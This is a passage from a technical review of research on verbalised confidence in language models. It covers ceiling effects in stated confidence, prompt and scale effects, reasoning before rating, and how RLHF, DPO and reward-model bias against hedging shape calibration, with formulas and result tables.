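4. It computes the share of right answers with low confidence, $F_p$, and fails a model if this is clearly 0.5 or more. D has 40/320 = 0.125 and E has 32/320 = 0.10.
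5. It computes the share of wrong answers with high confidence, $L$, and fails a model if this is 0.95 or more and its confidence interval starts above 0.90. D has 174/180 = 0.967, with an interval that starts at about 0.93, so it fails. E has 99/180 = 0.55.
6. It computes $F_p - (1 - L)$, which is positive when low confidence is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. A clearly positive value fails the model. E has 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35, so its reports point the right way.
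7. It reports the correlation between confidence and correctness, which does not affect the verdict.

If a value crosses a threshold but its interval includes acceptable values, the verdict is "Indeterminate".

All seven real models failed at step 1. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 never reported confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers each. Most of the screening happens at step 1. If a model reports high confidence in no more than 95 per cent of all its answers, but in at least 95 per cent of its wrong ones, it cannot report high confidence more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Step 5 can therefore catch only flat or backward reports, like those of Model D.

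Step 1 also doesn't test whether the answers are right. A model that stated 95 for its solid answers and between 55 and 65 for its doubtful ones would fail it, however well it told them apart. Model B from the earlier example, which reported 90 or 30 with an AUROC of 0.81, would fail for using only two values. Something like the first case occurred in the data. The least saturated model gave 95 or more to 72.4 per cent of its answers and at least 50 to over 95 per cent, so more than a fifth of its answers must have received between 50 and 94.

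"Invalid" therefore means that these models almost never marked an answer as more likely wrong than right. This is a serious fault for anyone using the reports as warnings, but it is a narrower finding than "uninformative", which is how the protocol defines "invalid". Cacioli supports the screen with his earlier work, in which models it called invalid had a mean AUROC of 0.357 and valid ones 0.624. But the seven models here had AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, so the best of them ranked its answers better than the average valid model in that work.

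### What is lost at 95

An AUROC of 0.68 may seem odd for reports that are nearly all the same. To see how it can happen, take a model that uses only two figures, 95 and something lower. If it gives the lower figure to a fraction $r$ of its right answers and a fraction $w$ of its wrong ones, then counting ties as half gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w - r}{2}$$

Suppose a model gives the lower of its two confidence figures to 10 of 320 right answers and 36 of 180 wrong ones. Only 9 per cent of its reports are below 95, but its AUROC is 0.58. Cacioli explains his results in the same way, attributing the ranking to the 3 to 13 per cent of reports below the ceiling. Differences within the ceiling may also have contributed, because he counts both 95 and 100 as ceiling reports, while AUROC ranks 100 above 95. He also describes the confidence of the two models that never went below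 50 as a constant. That can't be quite right, because a constant has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and the lowest AUROC among the seven models was 0.527.

The other 454 answers in this example all have a stated confidence of 95, and 310 of them are right. A correction such as Platt scaling uses only the stated figure, so it must give all 454 answers the same new value. The best value is 68, the percentage of them that are right. The average confidence is then correct, but the 144 wrong answers still have the same confidence as the 310 right ones. To separate them, a researcher needs more information from the model, such as a rating under a different prompt, the token probabilities or more samples.

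Averaging stated confidence over the seven models recovers a little information about individual questions. The mean had a rank correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. Cacioli takes this to show that the models carry information about individual questions that "does not survive the verbalised readout". But the averages are made of stated confidence, so some of that information survived, though only a little in each model's reports.

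### Other scales and other wordings

Cacioli also predicted that a scale of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", would rescue at least two of the models, but it rescued none. The ceiling effect disappeared in most of them, but accuracy collapsed too. Llama 3.1 was right in 65 per cent of its readable replies, but only 31 per cent of its replies were readable. The prompt may be the cause. It told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above", with no reasoning or explanation, but it was a system prompt and came before the question, so there was no answer above it.

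The numeric result has limits, most of which Cacioli lists. He used one minimal prompt, one set of trivia questions and small models compressed to run on a home computer. He also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so can hide a signal, as described earlier. He calls the study a test of default behaviour and leaves open whether a richer prompt would get valid reports from the same models.

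Larger models also concentrate their confidence reports on a few numbers, but they lose less information by doing so. In *Beyond 0–100* (cited earlier as *Rescaling confidence*), Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78 and 92 per cent of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68 per cent of its answers, and only 79 per cent of those were right. Even so, AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so a few numbers can carry a fair amount of information if the model uses them for different kinds of answer.

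Dai and Wang then changed the scale. Every model did significantly better with a scale of 0 to 20 than with 0 to 100, although the gains were modest. Metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that reaches 1 when the ratings capture all the available information about which answers are right, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale of 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave every model its lowest sensitivity. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range, so a high rating seems to partly reflect a preference for certain numbers.

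Rewording the question has fairly small effects on verbalised confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), the average stability score was 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for a rating. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than larger ones. Overstatement may also persist across paraphrases. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies the components that inflate stated confidence in a small Qwen model. With three other wordings of the question, between six and eight of the top ten components were the same. Trying several paraphrases of "how sure are you?" is therefore a weak test of what a model can report, and a better test probably has to change more than the phrasing.

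### What a different kind of prompt can do

Liu and colleagues tried many kinds of prompt in *MetaFaith*. They did not ask for a number, but measured how well the wording of a reply matched the model's sampling agreement. To score a reply, they first had a second model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) split it into separate assertions and rate how decisive each one sounded, from 0 to 1. They then drew 20 more replies to the same question and had the second model judge whether each supported the assertion. Support counts as 1, contradiction as 0 and no information as a half, and the average is the model's intrinsic confidence in that assertion. For $N$ assertions $A_n$, the faithfulness of the reply is

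$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might reply that the 1904 Olympics took place in Chicago and possibly opened in July. The claim about Chicago has a decisiveness of 1. Of the 20 samples, 12 support it and 8 contradict it, so the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The claim about July has a decisiveness of 0.5, and 9 samples support it while 11 contradict it, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. Faithfulness is 1 − (0.4 + 0.05)/2 = 0.775.

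A model whose intrinsic confidence is usually high could get a high average score by always sounding confident. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues average the score over levels of intrinsic confidence, giving each level equal weight. Without special instructions, the 16 models they tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The models rarely hedged, even when their samples disagreed widely.

Four short instructions to express uncertainty raised the score by up to 0.2. Their exact wording hardly mattered, and the best instruction differed from model to model. With the best instruction for each model and set of questions, average scores were between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers then added twelve more elaborate strategies, including worked examples, personas, promised rewards and a second pass to revise the answer. These raised the score by at most about 0.08 on average, and none helped in every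 case. Worked examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.59 to 0.63 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.60 to 0.55.

These gains may be even less impressive than they look, because hedging everything equally also raises the score. If a model gives every assertion the same decisiveness $d$, whatever its samples show, its expected score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = \frac{1}{2} + d(1-d)$$

This value is 0.50 when every assertion sounds certain, 0.59 when $d$ is 0.9, and 0.75 when $d$ is 0.5. A slight, uniform softening of tone would therefore produce most of the improvement that the standard prompts achieved. The correlations fit this reading, since across sets of questions and prompts, average decisiveness was clearly related to average intrinsic confidence in only two of the 16 models. The instructions seem to have affected how much the models hedged more than which answers they hedged.

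Liu and colleagues suspected that the models first needed to be led through an assessment of their own confidence. They wrote a master prompt that makes another model generate calibration prompts based on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The generated prompts tell the model being tested to reflect on how confident it is, put that into words, and treat uncertainty as a central part of the answer. The researchers used them as system prompts, without any training, on 14 models and 10 question sets.

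Liu and colleagues report that faithfulness improved by up to 61 per cent, and that human judges preferred the new replies to those from a simple uncertainty prompt 83 per cent of the time. The 61 per cent is the best case, and a higher score does not by itself prove that the hedges fell on the right assertions. But the models' weights were the same throughout, so someone who had stopped after the first four prompts, or even after the next twelve, would have underestimated how far a prompt could change what these models express. The failure of a calibration prompt is therefore evidence only about that prompt and others much like it.

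### Whose answer is it?

The prompt can also change confidence without any instruction about confidence. A chat model receives a conversation as messages from the user and the assistant, which is the model itself. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the researchers placed each of the four options for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, in either the assistant's message or the user's. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct and measured its confidence in three ways: the probability of "true" when the model judges the answer, a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

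The table shows how much confidence rose, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The open models are Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each in two sizes.

| Method | Six open models, four options | Six open models, no options listed | GPT-5.2, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 16.5 | 11.2 |
| Seven-step verbal scale | 26.8 | 19.6 | 22.2 |

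The averages combine models with very different effects. For stated percentages on the multiple-choice questions, the effect was 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also runs opposite to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers.

The ratings were incoherent in both positions. Only one of four options can be correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100 per cent. Their average total was 135 to 243 per cent for the user's answers, depending on the method, and 198 to 315 per cent for the model's own.

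Most of the model's "own" answers here were ones it would not have chosen, because the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message. The effect comes from the answer's position in the conversation, and perhaps a little from the wording, since one version of the question asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* suggests that the model is confident in whatever it appears to have generated, as if it would have written something else had it been unsure.

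The proposed remedy is to show the model its answer as if the user had written it. This reduces ECE by 9.8 to 26.1 points on average, depending on the method. As with calibration prompts, a lower ECE alone does not show that the ratings became more informative. Stronger evidence comes from one group of wrong answers. The models gave these a confidence near zero when they were presented as the user's, and up to 60 per cent when they were presented as the models' own. The models could evidently reject those answers, but their ratings did not show this when they were asked in the usual way.

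### The comparison depends on the prompt as well

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the text in front of an answer can change how a model's stated confidence compares with its token probabilities. Researchers often make this comparison, and when the probabilities rank a model's answers better than its stated figures do, it is natural to conclude that the model has uncertainty it does not express. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. Each model gave an answer and a probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated figure and the grade fixed, and computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different preceding texts.

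| Measure | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Token probabilities rank the same answers worse than the stated figures do after the bare question, but better after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better measure changed with the prompt, and the confidence intervals excluded zero under both prompts. The ECE for token probability is almost the same under both prompts, but the average probability was 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was always too high.

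The instruction caused most of the shift. Asking only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove stated confidence's advantage in AUROC. Given the same answers, a researcher who used the bare question might conclude that these models had little uncertainty left to express, while one who used the original prompt might conclude the opposite. Kim and Kang therefore recommend publishing the full prompt under which the probabilities were computed, and using the same prompt that will be used when the score is put into practice.

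They also had the models rate answers supplied by the researchers. These answers were always placed in the model's own reply, so differences between the ratings come from the answers themselves. Absurd answers, taken from unrelated questions, got an average confidence of only 0.18, so these models can give low figures when an answer is bad enough. But the average difference between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was 0.056, and in 22 per cent of pairs the wrong answer got the higher figure. The choice of name made a larger difference, as a correct answer in its standard form got 0.114 more confidence than the same answer under another accepted name.

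When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. This difference is small compared with the effect of position in the previous experiment, though the models and questions differ. It may reflect agreement with the answer's content, because nothing in the prompt identified who had written it.

### Reasoning before rating

Asking a model to think first changes the prompt's effect more than most rewordings do. Podolak and Verma (2025, *Read Your Own Mind*) controlled how long a model reasoned before giving an answer and a confidence rating. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, and 270 questions, about half mathematical and most of the rest factual. If the model finished reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they drew ten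 answers per question without reasoning and measured how widely the meanings varied, a form of sampling agreement.

| Method | Accuracy, all | AUROC, all | Accuracy, factual | AUROC, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating without reasoning | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Rating after about 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Variation among ten answers | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

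With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the confidence ratings reached an AUROC of 0.85 across all questions. Average confidence stayed near 95 per cent for right answers but fell to about 80 per cent for wrong ones. The factual questions are the cleaner test, because reasoning greatly improved the ratings there while barely changing accuracy.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no stored estimate of its uncertainty that it can read out when asked. They think it has to build one while reasoning, from how many alternatives it writes down, because its ratings were close to useless without reasoning. They also gave the written reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and used it to predict the final answer. The spread of its predictions identified wrong answers about as well as the first model's own ratings did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.85).

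The bottom row of their table counts against the strongest version of this claim, because the variation among ten answers had an AUROC of 0.88 even without reasoning. The model's output probabilities therefore already contained information about which answers were doubtful before it had written any alternatives. In this report's terms, the short-answer prompt left the model with unexpressed uncertainty. The model may have lacked a summary of that information that it could use in a one-line reply. Similarly, a person asked how many windows their house has must go through the rooms in their head before they can give a number, even though they already have the information.

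The experiment with the second reader is also less decisive than it seems. The system prompt told the model to reason "about your confidence" as well as about the answer, and the example that Podolak and Verma print contains remarks such as "My confidence is high". A reader could infer the rating from such remarks, whatever had caused them. The two sets of scores were about equally good at finding errors, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they did not agree closely on which answers to doubt.

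*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with models trained to reason at length, some by imitation and some with further reinforcement learning. Training to reason helped most on problems that need reasoning. On competition mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an ECE of 0.752 and the version trained on R1's reasoning had 0.240, while AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813. The improvement in ECE calls for caution because it came mainly from accuracy, which rose from 10 to 66 per cent. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 85 and 90 per cent respectively, so confidence did not fall.

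On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the same change of model raised ECE from 0.623 to 0.702 and left AUROC at about 0.61. Podolak and Verma used this model and got an AUROC of 0.84 on factual questions. They mixed SimpleQA with much easier trivia, so some of their result may come from recognising hard questions. That would still be useful, but it is different from knowing which of two equally hard questions the model got wrong.

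Declining a question is one way to express uncertainty, and training to reason also made smaller models do it less. Over two sets of factual questions, the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 unanswered, while the version trained on R1's reasoning left 76. The reasoning models with 14 or 32 billion parameters correctly answered 2 to 4 per cent of the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, with calibration errors between 0.65 and 0.72.

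Even with reasoning, the form of the request mattered. Zeng and colleagues also asked for the rating in a second message, after the answer. On competition mathematics, this cut the ECE of the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model from 0.752 to 0.289. On SimpleQA, it raised the ECE of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.324 to 0.551.

Longer reasoning tends to go with lower confidence. Zeng and colleagues found this on science questions, where longer chains also led to more wrong answers, and Cacioli found it in the one reasoning model he tested (rank correlation −0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty). A model could be using the length or hesitations of its own text as evidence, which would support the idea that reasoning creates the confidence estimate. But doubt present from the start could equally make the text longer and the rating lower.

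Editing the reasoning could help separate these possibilities. For questions on which the ten samples disagree, a researcher could delete the alternatives from the written reasoning before the model gives its rating. If confidence then rises to the usual 95, the rating depended on the text. If it stays low, some of the doubt must have affected the rating in another way.

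## Does training on human preferences remove uncertainty or only the statement of it?

Most models whose confidence ratings cluster at the top of the scale have been trained with RLHF or a similar method. The usual explanation is that raters tend to reject answers that hedge, so RLHF teaches the model to avoid hedging. If that is the only effect, the model remains uncertain but stops saying so. But RLHF can also push the probabilities of the answers towards 0 or 1, which could remove some of the uncertainty. There is evidence for both effects. Other stages of post-training also contribute a good deal, and tuned models can sometimes report uncertainty that their base models could not.

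### From raters to reward scores

The idea comes largely from two 2024 papers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". Raters showed a small bias against hedging and no preference for emphasis. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of chosen answers and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.72 per cent of chosen answers and 2.95 per cent of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged answers 9 per cent less often than plain ones. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so these figures do not come from human choices alone.

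An open-source reward model trained on these datasets reacted much more strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with replies built on 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Reward models usually turn a difference in scores into a predicted choice with the logistic function:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

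Under this formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7 per cent of the time, far more often than they did. Part of this discrepancy is to be expected, because answers in a preference dataset also differ in content, length and style, which usually matter more to raters than a hedge, whereas the capital-city replies differed mainly in phrasing. But when a model in training produces two answers that differ only in a hedge, the reward model may turn the raters' mild dislike of hedging into a near-fixed preference for the plain answer.

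The scores favour plain statements over emphatic ones, and plain statements are enough to make a model sound sure. When 25 people saw the beginnings of answers to hard trivia questions, they relied on plain statements nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. They chose to look up about 90 per cent of the hedged answers.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-3 models from successive stages of training. The base model and the version trained on example replies used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Most of their prompts asked for an expression of certainty or for step-by-step reasoning. When a model has to pick a phrase, the reward model scores emphatic ones above hedges.

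Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) assumes that an unbiased reward model should rank answers in this order: direct and right, hedged and right, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. Every reward model in the study significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer contained a hedge. Developers sometimes penalise length because reward models favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, without testing it directly, that this penalty could worsen the bias against hedging, since hedges add words.

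### Reward models that prefer a high number

The other 2024 paper, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. Leng, Huang and colleagues took answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and attached random confidence scores to them, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in the score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its original pair. The scores were random, so a high score was no evidence that the answer was good.

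They also compared two models before and after preference training. One was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The other was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The models' confidence ratings covered much of a 0 to 10 scale before this training, but were mostly near the top afterwards. In further experiments on six sets of questions, ordinary PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC, while accuracy generally improved.

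This account is incomplete, because the prompts for ordinary PPO in the six-dataset experiments did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model would rarely have had a chance to reward a high one. The tendency to give high scores must have carried over from something else in the training, perhaps a more assertive style of answering, but Leng and colleagues did not investigate how.

Their two remedies test the role of the reward model more directly. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached. If $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $h$ and $l$ a high and a low score, the training loss is

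$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\bigr) + \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss is small when the reward model prefers high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, scores what is left as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of past rewards, $\bar r$. With confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

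$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

An answer that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if the model states 90 per cent confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10 per cent. For an answer that scores 1 below the average, the gain and loss are reversed.

Both remedies gave lower ECE and higher AUROC than ordinary PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On school mathematics, PPO-M cut Llama's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Leng and colleagues also tried adding requests for confidence to the training prompts while keeping the old reward model, and this worked less well. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes some of the overconfidence.

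It is weaker evidence that the models had suitable uncertainty all along, because training can teach a new skill as well as reveal an existing one. Neither remedy uses the correct answers, so the model learns to predict how the reward model will judge its answer. Because the PPO-C adjustment is linear in $s$, stating 0 or 100 per cent always gives the highest expected reward. Rewards based on the Brier score avoid this problem.

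### What ideal training does to a hedge

A simple calculation shows how RLHF could hide uncertainty without removing any. RLHF usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\bigr)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts. If the model could adjust the probability of every answer to every question freely, the best solution would be

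$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the sum underneath makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a hedge lowers the reward by 1 unit and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of hedging by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. Suppose also that the model initially hedges half the time when it is unsure and a tenth of the time when it is sure.

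| State of the model | Hedging before | Hedging after | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 50% | 11.9% | 1 | 0.135 |
| Sure | 10% | 1.5% | 0.111 | 0.015 |

The odds of hedging are nine times higher in the unsure state, both before and after training. After training, a thousand replies sampled in each state would include about 119 hedges in the unsure state and 15 in the other, which is enough to tell the states apart easily. But a plain statement is now much more likely than a hedge in both states, so software that always picks the likelier reply would never show a hedge, and a user would see no difference. With this penalty, a hedge remains the likelier reply only if the starting model hedged more than 88 per cent of the time.

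The same thing can happen to a numerical rating. Suppose a model rates its confidence using only three figures, and the reward model gives 0 for "60", 0.5 for "80" and 1 for "95".

| Figure | Sure, before | Sure, after | Unsure, before | Unsure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 95 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Average rating | 87 | 92 | 74 | 85 |

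Before training, the most likely figure is 95 when the model is sure and 60 when it is unsure. After training, it is 95 in both cases, so the visible ratings are saturated. The average ratings still differ, by 7 points instead of 13, and a researcher with access to the probabilities could still rank the answers. In signal detection terms, training has shifted the criterion without changing the sensitivity.

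### How real training departs from the ideal

The calculation uses the same penalty for every hedge. If raters mainly dislike hedges on hard questions, where a direct answer seems more helpful, the penalty will be higher when the model is unsure. Raising it from 1 to 2 in that state cuts hedging there from 50 to 1.8 per cent. The rate when the model is sure is 1.5 per cent, so a hedge then gives almost no information about whether the model is unsure.

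A real model also cannot adjust its answer to each question separately, because the same weights produce all its answers. Training might most easily increase reward by making the model state everything flatly, regardless of its internal signal. Nothing in the training would then preserve the ninefold odds ratio.

DPO departs from the ideal in another way, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, work out. Let $\Delta$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The slope of the DPO loss is

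$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. In the ideal case, a reward difference of 1 changes the odds by a fixed factor and no more. But DPO's training data show only which answer someone preferred, and a single choice is compatible with an arbitrarily large difference in reward.

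Huang and colleagues tested this by training a Mistral model for ten passes over the same preference data. They counted near-certain errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Out of 22,267 factual questions, the model made 1,630 such errors after one pass and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6 to 43.8 per cent. Training with a version of DPO that caps the gap produced 1,559 such errors after eight passes, but after one pass the cap made almost no difference (1,591 errors against 1,630). The missing stopping point matters mostly in long training runs, and Huang and colleagues call the ten-pass experiment a stress test.

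### Sharpened probabilities

Near-certain errors are wrong answers to which the model assigns a probability close to 1, whether or not it hedges in words. A model can stop saying "maybe" while still giving "Chicago" a probability of 0.55. If training raises that probability to 0.95, little doubt remains in the output probabilities either, and sampling ten answers will probably not reveal it.

Training can make a model's probabilities more extreme without removing the information they carry about which answers are likely to be correct. Suppose a model gives its leading answer odds of 9 to 1 on an easy question and 3 to 2 on a hard one. If training squares the odds, the probabilities rise from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.99 and 0.69. If the original probabilities were calibrated, the new ones are too high, but the easy question still ranks above the hard one, and a correction fitted to questions with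 known answers could restore the original figures. Information is lost if training changes the odds on different questions by amounts unrelated to correctness. For example, if it multiplies the odds by 2 on the easy question and by 20 on the hard one, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.97, and the order reverses. No relabelling of the output probabilities could then recover the original ranking.

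Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found sharpening of the harmless kind in Qwen3-4B, a small model whose training ended with reinforcement learning. After each trivia answer, they asked the model whether it was correct and calculated its confidence by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The system looked something up when this confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of look-ups only from 25.0 to 30.6 per cent, so very few answers had a confidence between those values. The confidences still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83.

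### Before and after post-training

The belief that post-training damages calibration predates the work on reward models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model could judge its own answers by the probability it gave to "true". Later papers routinely cite that study and OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report for the claim that token probabilities are well calibrated in base models and less so in RLHF models. Tian and colleagues added in 2023 that RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, which would mean that training had harmed the probabilities more than the stated confidence.

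A larger comparison also found that tuning made the models' probabilities less well calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six base models and their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the four answer letters. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models and 0.220 for the tuned models in their normal chat format. Without the chat format, the tuned models still had an ECE of 0.193, so most of the increase comes from the changed weights. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points overall.

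Tian and colleagues' finding did not hold for these models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the tuned models for percentages, average ECE was 0.608, far worse than for the answer letters. This result depends heavily on the set-up, because three of every four options the models rated were wrong.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need checkpoints from before and after it. Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example replies. The second, DPO, is the preference training. In the last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers. The table gives results for 22,267 factual questions. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads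 its probability over possible first tokens, so a lower value means the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens.

| Checkpoint | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.1% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning on example replies (SFT) accounted for 25 per cent of the total rise in near-certain errors, preference training (DPO) for 46 per cent and RLVR for 29 per cent. Their shares of the fall in entropy were 48, 40 and 13 per cent. Preference training therefore accounted for less than half of the change on either measure, and for less of the fall in entropy than SFT did. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so the shares may differ for another sequence of stages.

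The more than thirteenfold rise in near-certain errors also overstates the decline in calibration, because the model gave about four times as many near-certain answers at the end of training as at the beginning. Most of the additional answers were right, and the share of near-certain answers that were wrong roughly tripled. Calibration still declined, since answers with a probability of 0.95 or more should be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, and only the base model met that standard.

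For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives 38 near-certain errors in one table, 63 in another, and 23 in a third once the two question sets are added together. The direction is the same each time, but the counts vary too much to give the exact multiples much weight.

Its own figures also cast doubt on its claim that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. With a bare prompt instead of the chat format, the tuned Mistral model made 864 near-certain errors, down from 1,630, while the base model made 63. On that comparison, the weights alone produce about half of the increase over the base model. The proportion is about a third for Qwen3-8B and about 15 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The chat format mattered much less in the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who measured average calibration error rather than the number of extreme mistakes.

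In a second series of checkpoints, ending with Zephyr, near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. These numbers are hard to compare because the later models answered in whole sentences. Many words in a sentence could easily have been different, which lowers the average token probability even when the name given as the answer has a high probability. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer first-token entropy, which fell at both stages. But the first token of a sentence is often a word like "The", so low entropy may partly reflect a stock opening. Zephyr's preference data also came from AI feedback, so this series is weak evidence about human raters.

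Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can cause overconfidence without any preference training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models through ten passes of fine-tuning and found that average token probabilities often rose while answer quality fell. Measures based on how much a model's outputs vary tended to become relatively underconfident.

Xie and colleagues compared the stages in a more controlled way by training Qwen3-4B further with SFT, DPO or GRPO (a reinforcement learning method related to PPO) on the same data each time. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, of "yes" in the same check as before. They averaged the results over seven sets of questions.

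| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

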